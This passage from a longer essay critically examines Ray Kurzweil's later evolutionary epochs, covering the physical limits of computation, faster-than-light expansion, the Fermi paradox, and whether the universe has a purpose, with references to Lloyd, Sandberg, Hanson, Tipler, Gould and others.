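Kurzweil tends to answer by broadening the meaning of "human". In 2005 he wrote that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will come out of a civilisation that already combines people and machines. In the remarks that Fortune printed in November 2026, he described putting language into a machine as "a way of us expanding who we are". If any machine that people build counts as part of them, the merger can't fail, but that definition can't reassure anyone who worries about being left behind. Kurzweil also told BBC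 Science Focus that the Singularity is the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is part of us.

It seems better to keep the stricter definition and accept that Epoch Five might not happen. A future without a merger would fit the pattern of the earlier epochs well. Brains grew from DNA's instructions and became the site of the fastest change without merging with DNA, which carried on. Machines could take over from brains in the same way, and people would carry on much as bacteria have. Indirection would work just as well without a merger. The merger matters because it keeps humans at the leading edge, and that needs a separate argument.

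### How much can matter compute?

Epoch Six begins when intelligence has used up the capacity of the matter near Earth and starts to spread. Kurzweil calls matter saturated when its patterns compute as well as physics allows. Most of the figures below come from the epilogue to his 2005 book, but the limit for one kilogram comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd.

| System | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
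| One human brain | 10^16 to 10^19 |
| All human brains | about 10^26 |
| A "cold" one-kilogram computer | 10^42 |
| One kilogram at Lloyd's limit | 5 × 10^50 |
| Human-machine civilisation in 2099 | 10^60 |
| The universe | about 10^90 |

In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), Lloyd started from a theorem in quantum mechanics that a system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/πħ distinct states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Converting one kilogram of matter entirely to energy yields about 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a maximum of 5 × 10^50 operations per second. The resulting computer would be a plasma at about a billion degrees.

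Kurzweil's cold computer is hundreds of millions of times slower, and he bases it on an ordinary rock. He estimates that each of the rock's 10^27 or so bits changes state about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^42 changes per second. The rock stays cool, but nobody is controlling those changes or reading an answer from them. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so a computer that erased one bit in each of 10^42 operations per second would give off over ten thousand times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. Kurzweil proposes to avoid this heat through reversible computing, which doesn't erase information. To give off no more heat than a kettle, his computer could erase only about one bit in every 10^18 operations, and correcting errors normally involves erasing bits.

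If the 10^42 figure is right, Epoch Six is less urgent than it sounds, because the civilisation of 2099 would need only 10^18 kilograms of such computers, about the mass of an asteroid 90 kilometres across.

Kurzweil's ceiling of 10^90 cps for the universe matches Lloyd's estimate of its memory, not its speed. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), Lloyd estimated that the universe can hold about 10^90 bits, leaving gravity aside, and can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, an average of about 10^102 per second. Kurzweil's ceiling is more cautious than it had to be, both by Lloyd's estimate of speed and by the performance of Kurzweil's own cold computer. At that performance, the roughly 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter in the observable universe would be enough for 10^95 cps.

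### Three hundred years, or billions

Kurzweil (2002), in *The Intelligent Universe*, argued that the whole universe could be saturated within 300 years if the speed of light turns out not to be a limit. Computing capacity, he said, grows at least a thousandfold per decade, which is about one doubling a year. Over 30 decades this gives

(10^3)^30 = 10^90

and he compared the result with Lloyd's 10^90 bits. The comparison mixes up a growth factor with an amount of memory. In the same talk he put the world's machines at millions of times less than 10^26 cps, so they stood at about 10^20. Getting from there to 10^90 cps takes only 23 decades, and the slip again works against him.

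The speed of light is the main obstacle to filling the universe. Kurzweil says that getting around it is a conjecture. He mentions wormholes, and he accepts that experiments with entangled particles transmit only randomness, not information. Physicists still know of no way to send a message faster than light.

With the speed of light as the limit, growth slows drastically. Once a civilisation has saturated the matter around it, it can grow only by reaching more, and the volume within reach increases at best as the cube of time. As the frontier moves from 100 to 200 light-years, the volume grows eightfold. That is three doublings in a century, whereas doubling every year would mean a hundred. The volume can double within a year only until the frontier is about 3.8 light-years away, closer than the nearest star beyond the Sun. After a thousand years, the next doubling takes 260 years. So a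 civilisation spreading at the speed of light would slow down with age, as Kurzweil believed in 1999 that the cosmos itself does.

The expansion of the universe adds a further limit, because distant galaxies are receding ever faster. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated that this caps the information any civilisation can ever process, and that Moore's law can't continue for more than about 600 years. At one doubling every eighteen months, 600 years allows 400 doublings, more than the 300 in Kurzweil's argument, so distance is the tighter constraint. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, put the region that people could ever affect, even with a signal sent today, at about 16.5 billion light-years in radius. The observable universe has a radius of 46 billion light-years, so this region is less than 5 per cent of its volume.

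Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in Six Hours*, worked out how a civilisation might take Mercury apart to build solar collectors, then use about six hours of the Sun's output to launch self-copying probes towards other galaxies. The probes could still reach over a hundred million galaxies at half the speed of light, and about four billion at 99 per cent of the speed of light. The engineering is far beyond anyone today, but it breaks no known law of physics. So Epoch Six could happen in a smaller form, over billions of years.

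### The silent sky

If filling a galaxy is feasible, it is strange that nobody seems to have done it. Kurzweil concludes that we are probably first. His argument in the 2002 talk runs as follows:

1. There are so many planets that, even if very few produce civilisations, there should be millions of them.
2. They would have arisen at different times, so many would be millions or billions of years ahead of us.
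3. A civilisation with even crude mechanical computers needs only a few centuries to saturate its surroundings.
4. We would notice the results, unless every one of these civilisations chose to hide.
5. We see nothing, so the millions of civilisations probably don't exist.

The argument would hold even if the third premise were far off. That premise looks like the weak one because it depends on the law of accelerating returns, but if saturation took a million years instead of a few centuries, a civilisation with a billion-year lead would still have finished long ago.

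*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) undermines the first premise. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for each step, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. The paper gives an example with nine steps and a hundred billion stars. If each step has a one-in-ten chance, the galaxy should contain about a hundred civilisations. If each chance could instead be anything from zero to one in five, the average is still a hundred, but the galaxy is empty about a fifth of the time. Real uncertainty about the origin of life is far greater than in this example. After taking the silent sky into account, the paper puts the probability that we are alone in the observable universe at 39 to 85 per cent. This supports Kurzweil's conclusion but makes his argument for it less necessary, because an empty sky was never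 very surprising.

Robin Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, draw a different conclusion from the same silence. In their model, some civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and prevent new ones from arising in the space they take. Their light arrives only shortly before they do, so most observers they haven't yet reached see no sign of them. The model suggests that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. In that case we are not first, and our expansion in Epoch Six would stop where another civilisation's territory began. The estimate depends on humanity having appeared surprisingly early, which may not be true if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support advanced life.

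Kurzweil's claim that our civilisation is the first becomes much more demanding if, as he hopes, expansion can outpace light. If expansion is limited to light speed, we need only be ahead of civilisations whose expansion could have reached us or become visible by now. If a civilisation can fill the whole universe in 300 years, nobody anywhere can have had a head start of more than about three centuries, or they would already be here. Kurzweil replies that someone has to be first, and that we wouldn't be having the conversation if it were not us. That explains why the first civilisation would find itself alone, but gives no independent reason to think that faster-than-light expansion is possible.

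## Does the universe have a goal?

Kurzweil's name for Epoch Six, "The Universe Wakes Up", could mean that matter computes, that it behaves intelligently, or that it has experiences. Suppose the universe fills up with computers that prove theorems, move stars and compose music, but nothing in it feels anything. That universe would be awake in the first two senses, but in the third it would be less awake than today's universe, where people and dogs have experiences.

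When Kurzweil says the universe "wakes up", he must at least mean that it does organised computation that solves problems, which is close to intelligent behaviour. If computing alone were enough, a rock would be awake, even though he accepts that nearly all the changes in its atoms are random.

By "waking up", Kurzweil also means gaining subjective experience. In an imagined conversation in his 2005 book, he says that the universe isn't conscious yet but will be, then corrects himself to say that very little of it is conscious today. On this view, waking up is a matter of degree. It began when the first animal felt something, and Epoch Six would extend it to the rest of matter. Kurzweil also writes that a world without subjective experience "may as well not exist", which would apply even to a universe full of computers if they felt nothing.

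In Kurzweil's view, nobody could tell the two outcomes apart, because no objective test can conclusively detect consciousness. In a reply to the philosopher John Searle, he imagines scientists finding a brain feature that is present whenever humans are conscious. Finding it in a snail would suggest that the snail is conscious too, but human consciousness might also depend on something else that all humans share and snails lack. The same doubt would apply to a galaxy of computers.

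Kurzweil expects people to accept machines as conscious because the machines will make them laugh and cry, but he calls this a political and psychological prediction. He also describes the universe's awakening as "an informed understanding" that rests on ordinary science, which is odd because, by his own account, science can't establish the part about consciousness.

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that merging with AI will expand consciousness along with intelligence. According to a Cato Institute review, he now borrows panprotopsychism from the philosopher David Chalmers and treats consciousness as a fundamental force that other physical forces can't explain. In Chalmers's version, the basic ingredients of matter aren't conscious but have properties that add up to consciousness in the right arrangement. If that's true, "wakes up" is a good description, since matter would already have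 the makings of experience. But nobody knows which arrangements produce consciousness, so the idea doesn't settle whether the computers of Epoch Six would feel anything.

The phrase also suggests a single mind. In a dialogue with Bill Gates in the 2005 book, Kurzweil says that machines will be able to merge while remaining individuals. That is easier to picture inside one building than across the Milky Way, which light takes about 100,000 years to cross. A message from one edge to the other and its reply would take 200,000 years. Unless something can travel faster than light, an awakened universe would probably contain a vast number of separate minds.

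### Direction, inevitability and purpose

Whether the universe will wake up and whether it was meant to are separate questions. History can have a direction that nothing guarantees, and it can have an inevitable end that nobody intended. A cup of coffee inevitably cools to room temperature, for example, but cooling isn't its purpose. Kurzweil has made claims about direction, inevitability and purpose, often without distinguishing them.

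| Kurzweil's statement | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| Evolution creates patterns of increasing order (2005) | A direction |
| Humans are central because they started technological evolution (2005) | A direction, and a claim about who caused its latest stage |
| A universe of intelligent matter is the "ultimate destiny" (2005) | Inevitability |
| The Singularity's "full story has not yet been written" (2005) | A doubt about inevitability |
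| The universe's fate is "a decision yet to be made" (1999) | No fixed end: intelligent beings will choose one |
| The universe was set up so that evolution could produce people (2002) | Purpose, if he meant it literally |
| The universe's purpose is greater intelligence and knowledge (2005) | Purpose |

Kurzweil's remark about human centrality comes in the epilogue to the 2005 book, where he quotes the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's view that the great scientific revolutions all knocked humans off a pedestal. Kurzweil replies that we are central after all, because our ability to model the world and our "modest-looking thumbs" were enough to start technology. This makes humans central as a cause, in the way that a skier who sets off an avalanche is central to it. It doesn't imply that the universe had the goal of producing humans.

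Kurzweil's claim of inevitability conflicts with other things he says. He writes that the full story is still unwritten, as a warning that the Singularity will also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations. He thinks a serious derailment is unlikely, since two world wars did not affect the trends he follows. But he also lists self-destruction as one reason a particular alien civilisation might be silent, so he accepts that it can happen. He thinks ours is probably the only civilisation, so if we destroyed ourselves, there would probably be nobody else to wake the universe up.

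The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, makes a similar point using the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. He concludes that humanity probably has no fixed destiny, only hard choices. This seems right, and Kurzweil could still be right about the direction of history so far.

Kurzweil's most direct statement about purpose before his 2005 book came in a magazine interview, *The technology of universal intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2003). Asked whether the expansion of intelligence was an end in itself, he compared the question to asking about the purpose of life. He said that we will eventually saturate the matter around us with intelligence, and "I suppose you could say that's an end in itself". Two years later he wrote, less hesitantly, that the universe has the same purpose as our lives, to move towards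 greater intelligence and knowledge, though he presented this as his personal philosophy and not as a doctrine for others.

In the same interview, Kurzweil complained that cosmologists discuss whether the universe will collapse or expand forever without considering that an intelligent civilisation might decide the outcome. This is the most defensible version of his view, because it requires only that the civilisation have goals, not that the universe itself have one. Animals have wanted things for hundreds of millions of years, and engineers have reshaped much of the Earth to suit human plans. If Epoch Six happened, nearly all matter might serve the purposes of intelligent beings, even though no purpose had brought those beings into existence.

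The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) think Kurzweil goes further than this. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they argue that his law of accelerating returns began as a reflection on computer hardware and ended up as an "intrinsic teleology of the universe" (teleology is explanation by a goal). They cite the words "meaning" and "purpose" on the opening page of his first chapter as evidence. But Kurzweil says there only that he had tried to understand the meaning and purpose of the upheaval he had witnessed. His later statement about the purpose of the universe would have been much better evidence.

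Fisher and Severini's more important point is that teleology removes the conditions from the forecast. They contrast Kurzweil with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers a posthuman future likely provided that current technological trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Someone who takes acceleration to be a law of the universe can skip both conditions. They also describe an earlier attempt at such a law. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling, proposed a "Law of Acceleration" and later extended it to thought. He predicted that technological progress would be heading toward infinity by 2025 at the latest.

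### Constants that suit us

Kurzweil's account of Epoch One raises the puzzle that there would apparently have been no atoms, stars or living things if certain constants of physics had been slightly different. People often take this as evidence of a plan. In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil said that the universe was "set up in an exquisitely specific way so that" evolution could lead to the people in his audience. The words "set up" and "so that" suggest a designer. In 2005, Kurzweil was more careful. He noted that some people see a divine hand, while others appeal to the anthropic principle, the idea that only a universe that allowed us to evolve could have us in it to ask the question.

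The anthropic principle explains a lot if there are many universes with different constants. Most would be empty, and observers would find themselves in one of the exceptions. It explains much less if there is only one. The philosopher John Leslie compares the single-universe case to a prisoner who faces fifty marksmen and survives because they all miss. The prisoner could not have noticed any other result, but would still be right to wonder why they missed.

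The physical constants permit intelligence, but that doesn't show that the universe has a goal. Nobody knows what values the constants could have taken or how likely each was, so nobody can say how lucky we are. The same constants also permit bacteria, black holes and a great deal of empty space, so it takes a further argument to show that intelligence is the goal.

Kurzweil tries to find a goal for the universe in a theory by the physicist Lee Smolin. Smolin proposes that each black hole gives rise to a new universe whose constants differ slightly from its parent's. Universes that make many black holes leave many descendants, so after enough generations most universes have constants that favour black holes. Some of the same conditions, such as plentiful carbon, also favour life. The writer James Gardner suggests that intelligent beings create the new universes and that the constants work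 like DNA.

Kurzweil links black holes to intelligence through computing. Once a computer is as efficient as physics allows, the only way to make it more powerful is to add mass, and with enough mass it collapses into a black hole. A well-organised black hole would therefore be the most powerful computer possible, and he concludes that a universe optimised for black holes is also optimised for intelligence. But he also says that most black holes, like most rocks, compute nothing useful. Selection for the number of black holes would not favour the organised ones, so his conclusion doesn't follow. Even if it did, selection among universes would work without anyone aiming at the result, as natural selection does among animals.

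### Evolution can't look ahead

Kurzweil also brings purpose into his scheme by defining order as a measure of how well information fits a purpose. He writes that the purpose of life is to move towards greater order, which, taken literally, means that the purpose of life is to fit a purpose better. He avoids this circularity when he names knowledge and intelligence as the purpose instead, but then rising order no longer shows that the universe is heading towards them.

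In biology, the purpose in the definition is survival, but only as a figure of speech. Organisms that were bad at surviving left fewer descendants, so the result looks as though somebody had wanted survivors. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2007) reports that Ernst Mayr, Theodosius Dobzhansky and George Gaylord Simpson, three founders of modern evolutionary theory, all insisted that evolution has no goals. The first chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates, lived more than half a billion years ago, and natural selection could not have favoured them for the computers their descendants would one day build.

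Tipler also cites the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that a planet with single-celled life has less than one chance in 10^1,000,000 of producing an intelligent species. It is hard to put much weight on this number, because any particular path through evolution is extremely improbable. The chance of intelligence evolving depends on how many different paths lead to it, which nobody knows.

Tipler thinks physics supports the idea of a goal, which biologists had rejected. Under a rule of quantum mechanics called unitarity, the complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time. The complete state of the far future would therefore determine the present just as well as that of the past does. Tipler calls this teleology. He also argues that the known laws of physics are consistent with one another only if the universe eventually collapses, intelligent life survives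 to the end, and its knowledge grows without limit. He had already argued in a 1994 book that life could draw unlimited energy from the collapse, which makes his cosmology a forerunner of Epoch Six.

But laws that work both forward and backward in time don't amount to a purpose. An astronomer can calculate the Moon's position today from an eclipse in 2100, even though the Moon isn't moving in order to cause that eclipse. Tipler's cosmology is also a riskier basis for Epoch Six than Kurzweil's, because it requires the universe's expansion to stop accelerating, while Kurzweil's requires only that technology keep improving.

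### A direction without a goal

The best defence of Kurzweil is that a trend can be perfectly real without a goal. Several scientists have proposed one that covers much of his history. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, measures the energy that flows through a system each second for every unit of its mass. In watts per kilogram, his estimates are:

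| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Stars and galaxies | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Plants and animals | 0.1 to 10 |
| Hunter-gatherers | 4 |
| Early farmers | 10 |
| Average person today | 50 |
| Heavy technology users in rich countries | 200 |

The figures for people are all the energy they use, including fuel, divided by the mass of their bodies. The rise is large, but it doesn't require a planner. Even people who reject cosmic purpose find it hard to avoid the language of purpose. Chaisson calls evolution "unceasing, uncaring, and unpredictable", but in the next sentence he writes that new forms of complexity are "destined to emerge".

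Energy flow doesn't track intelligence very closely. A full electric kettle that weighs two kilograms and draws two kilowatts scores 1,000 watts per kilogram, well above anything in the table, while a human brain scores about 14. The computers Kurzweil imagines for Epoch Six would use reversible computing to minimize wasted energy, so their score on Chaisson's measure could fall even as their computing power, Kurzweil's measure of progress, rose.

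In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry come closer to Kurzweil's idea of an epoch. They list eight changes in how living things store and pass on information, from the first populations of copying molecules to human language. The list includes sex and multicellular bodies, which Kurzweil doesn't treat as separate epochs, but not brains. They see no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time. They argue that we have to explain each transition by what it did for the organisms involved, not by what it later made possible.

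Gould went further in *Full House* (1996), arguing that life began about as simple as it could be, so it had much more room to become complex than simpler. He compares this to a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. Each step is equally likely to go either way, but the drunkard always ends up in the gutter because the wall blocks the other side. Similarly, the maximum complexity of life could increase over time even if evolution did not favor complexity, and most organisms would remain bacteria, as they have.

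This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's first three epochs, because he follows only the organisms furthest from the wall. The objection is weaker for technology, because engineers try to make computers faster rather than changing them at random. From Epoch Four onwards, there is a push in one direction, and it comes from people.

A more recent proposal would help Kurzweil more. In *On the Roles of Function and Selection in Evolving Systems* (2023), Michael Wong and colleagues use a quantity called functional information:

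I = −log₂ F

Here F is the fraction of all possible arrangements of a system that perform some function at least as well as a chosen standard. If one RNA molecule in a million can grip a target tightly enough, the functional information is about 20 bits. If only one in a billion can, it is about 30 bits. Wong and colleagues propose that this quantity increases whenever many arrangements of a system undergo selection for a function. They count persistence as a function, so minerals and stars can evolve, as animals do.

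This would give Kurzweil's idea of order the measurement it lacks and Epoch One a kind of selection. It still wouldn't put all six epochs on one scale, because somebody has to choose the function before counting the bits, and there is no obvious way to compare 30 bits for binding to a molecule with 30 bits for playing chess. Selection for persistence also doesn't involve a goal, because it only means that some things last longer than others.

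### How likely were the steps?

A drift towards complexity does not guarantee brains or technology. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is probably very hard to evolve. Humans took around four billion years to appear, and the brightening Sun may make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly another billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we would probably have appeared earlier. If it usually takes far longer than a planet has, it will tend to appear late on the few planets where it evolves at all, as it did on ours. Later writers call the improbable transitions leading to intelligence "hard steps".

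Daniel Mills and colleagues dispute this in *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life* (2025). They suggest that evolution had to wait for conditions on Earth to change. Large animals, for instance, needed more oxygen than the early atmosphere contained, and their evolution may not have been difficult once there was enough. A step may also look unique because other lineages took it and died out without leaving evidence we can see, or because the first to succeed left no room for others.

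If Mills and colleagues are right, the evolution of intelligence was less of a fluke, which supports the claim that the direction Kurzweil describes was more or less inevitable. But slow chemical changes in the oceans and air would then have set the pace, whereas his law requires evolution to set it by building on its own results. If the transitions were likely, it is also harder to explain why we seem to be alone. Kurzweil wants intelligence to be the universe's destiny and ours to be the first civilisation, but evidence for one tends to count against the other. He could say that the outcome became inevitable only once a species had technology, but then the first three epochs were partly luck.

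### The charge of religion

Many critics think this is religion under another name, and Fisher and Severini cite half a dozen. Bess compares Kurzweil with the philosopher Hegel, who saw history as a divine Spirit returning to itself, and with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who believed that evolution was leading towards a final union of minds with God. In all three accounts, Bess says, the universe is like an acorn that grows into an oak by following a purpose already inside it. He objects that nobody can verify or falsify such a story without seeing the whole of history from outside.

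The comparison fits Kurzweil's remarks about purpose better than his law. An acorn contains instructions for an oak, but in his account DNA contains no instructions for computers, and each stage only provides tools that the next happens to use. He also places God at the end of the story, rather than at the beginning as a creator. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered "Not yet". In the 2005 book he writes that evolution moves towards the qualities people ascribe to God, such as knowledge, creativity and love, but never reaches infinite levels of them.

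Kurzweil denies that his view is a matter of faith. The writer George Gilder had said it offers a substitute to people who have lost their belief in God, and Kurzweil replied that he wasn't looking for one. He began studying technological trends because he wanted to time his inventions well, and the larger conclusions came later. But in the dialogue with Gates he says that "we need a new religion", one that would keep the traditional respect for consciousness, add a respect for knowledge and do without a charismatic leader.

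How Kurzweil arrived at his views doesn't show whether they are religious, and they could be true even if they are. It makes more sense to judge them one at a time. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 can be publicly proven wrong, unlike most prophecies. His belief that the universe exists for the sake of intelligence makes no prediction that could be tested this way. The critics have a point about that belief, and Kurzweil partly concedes it by calling the belief his personal philosophy.
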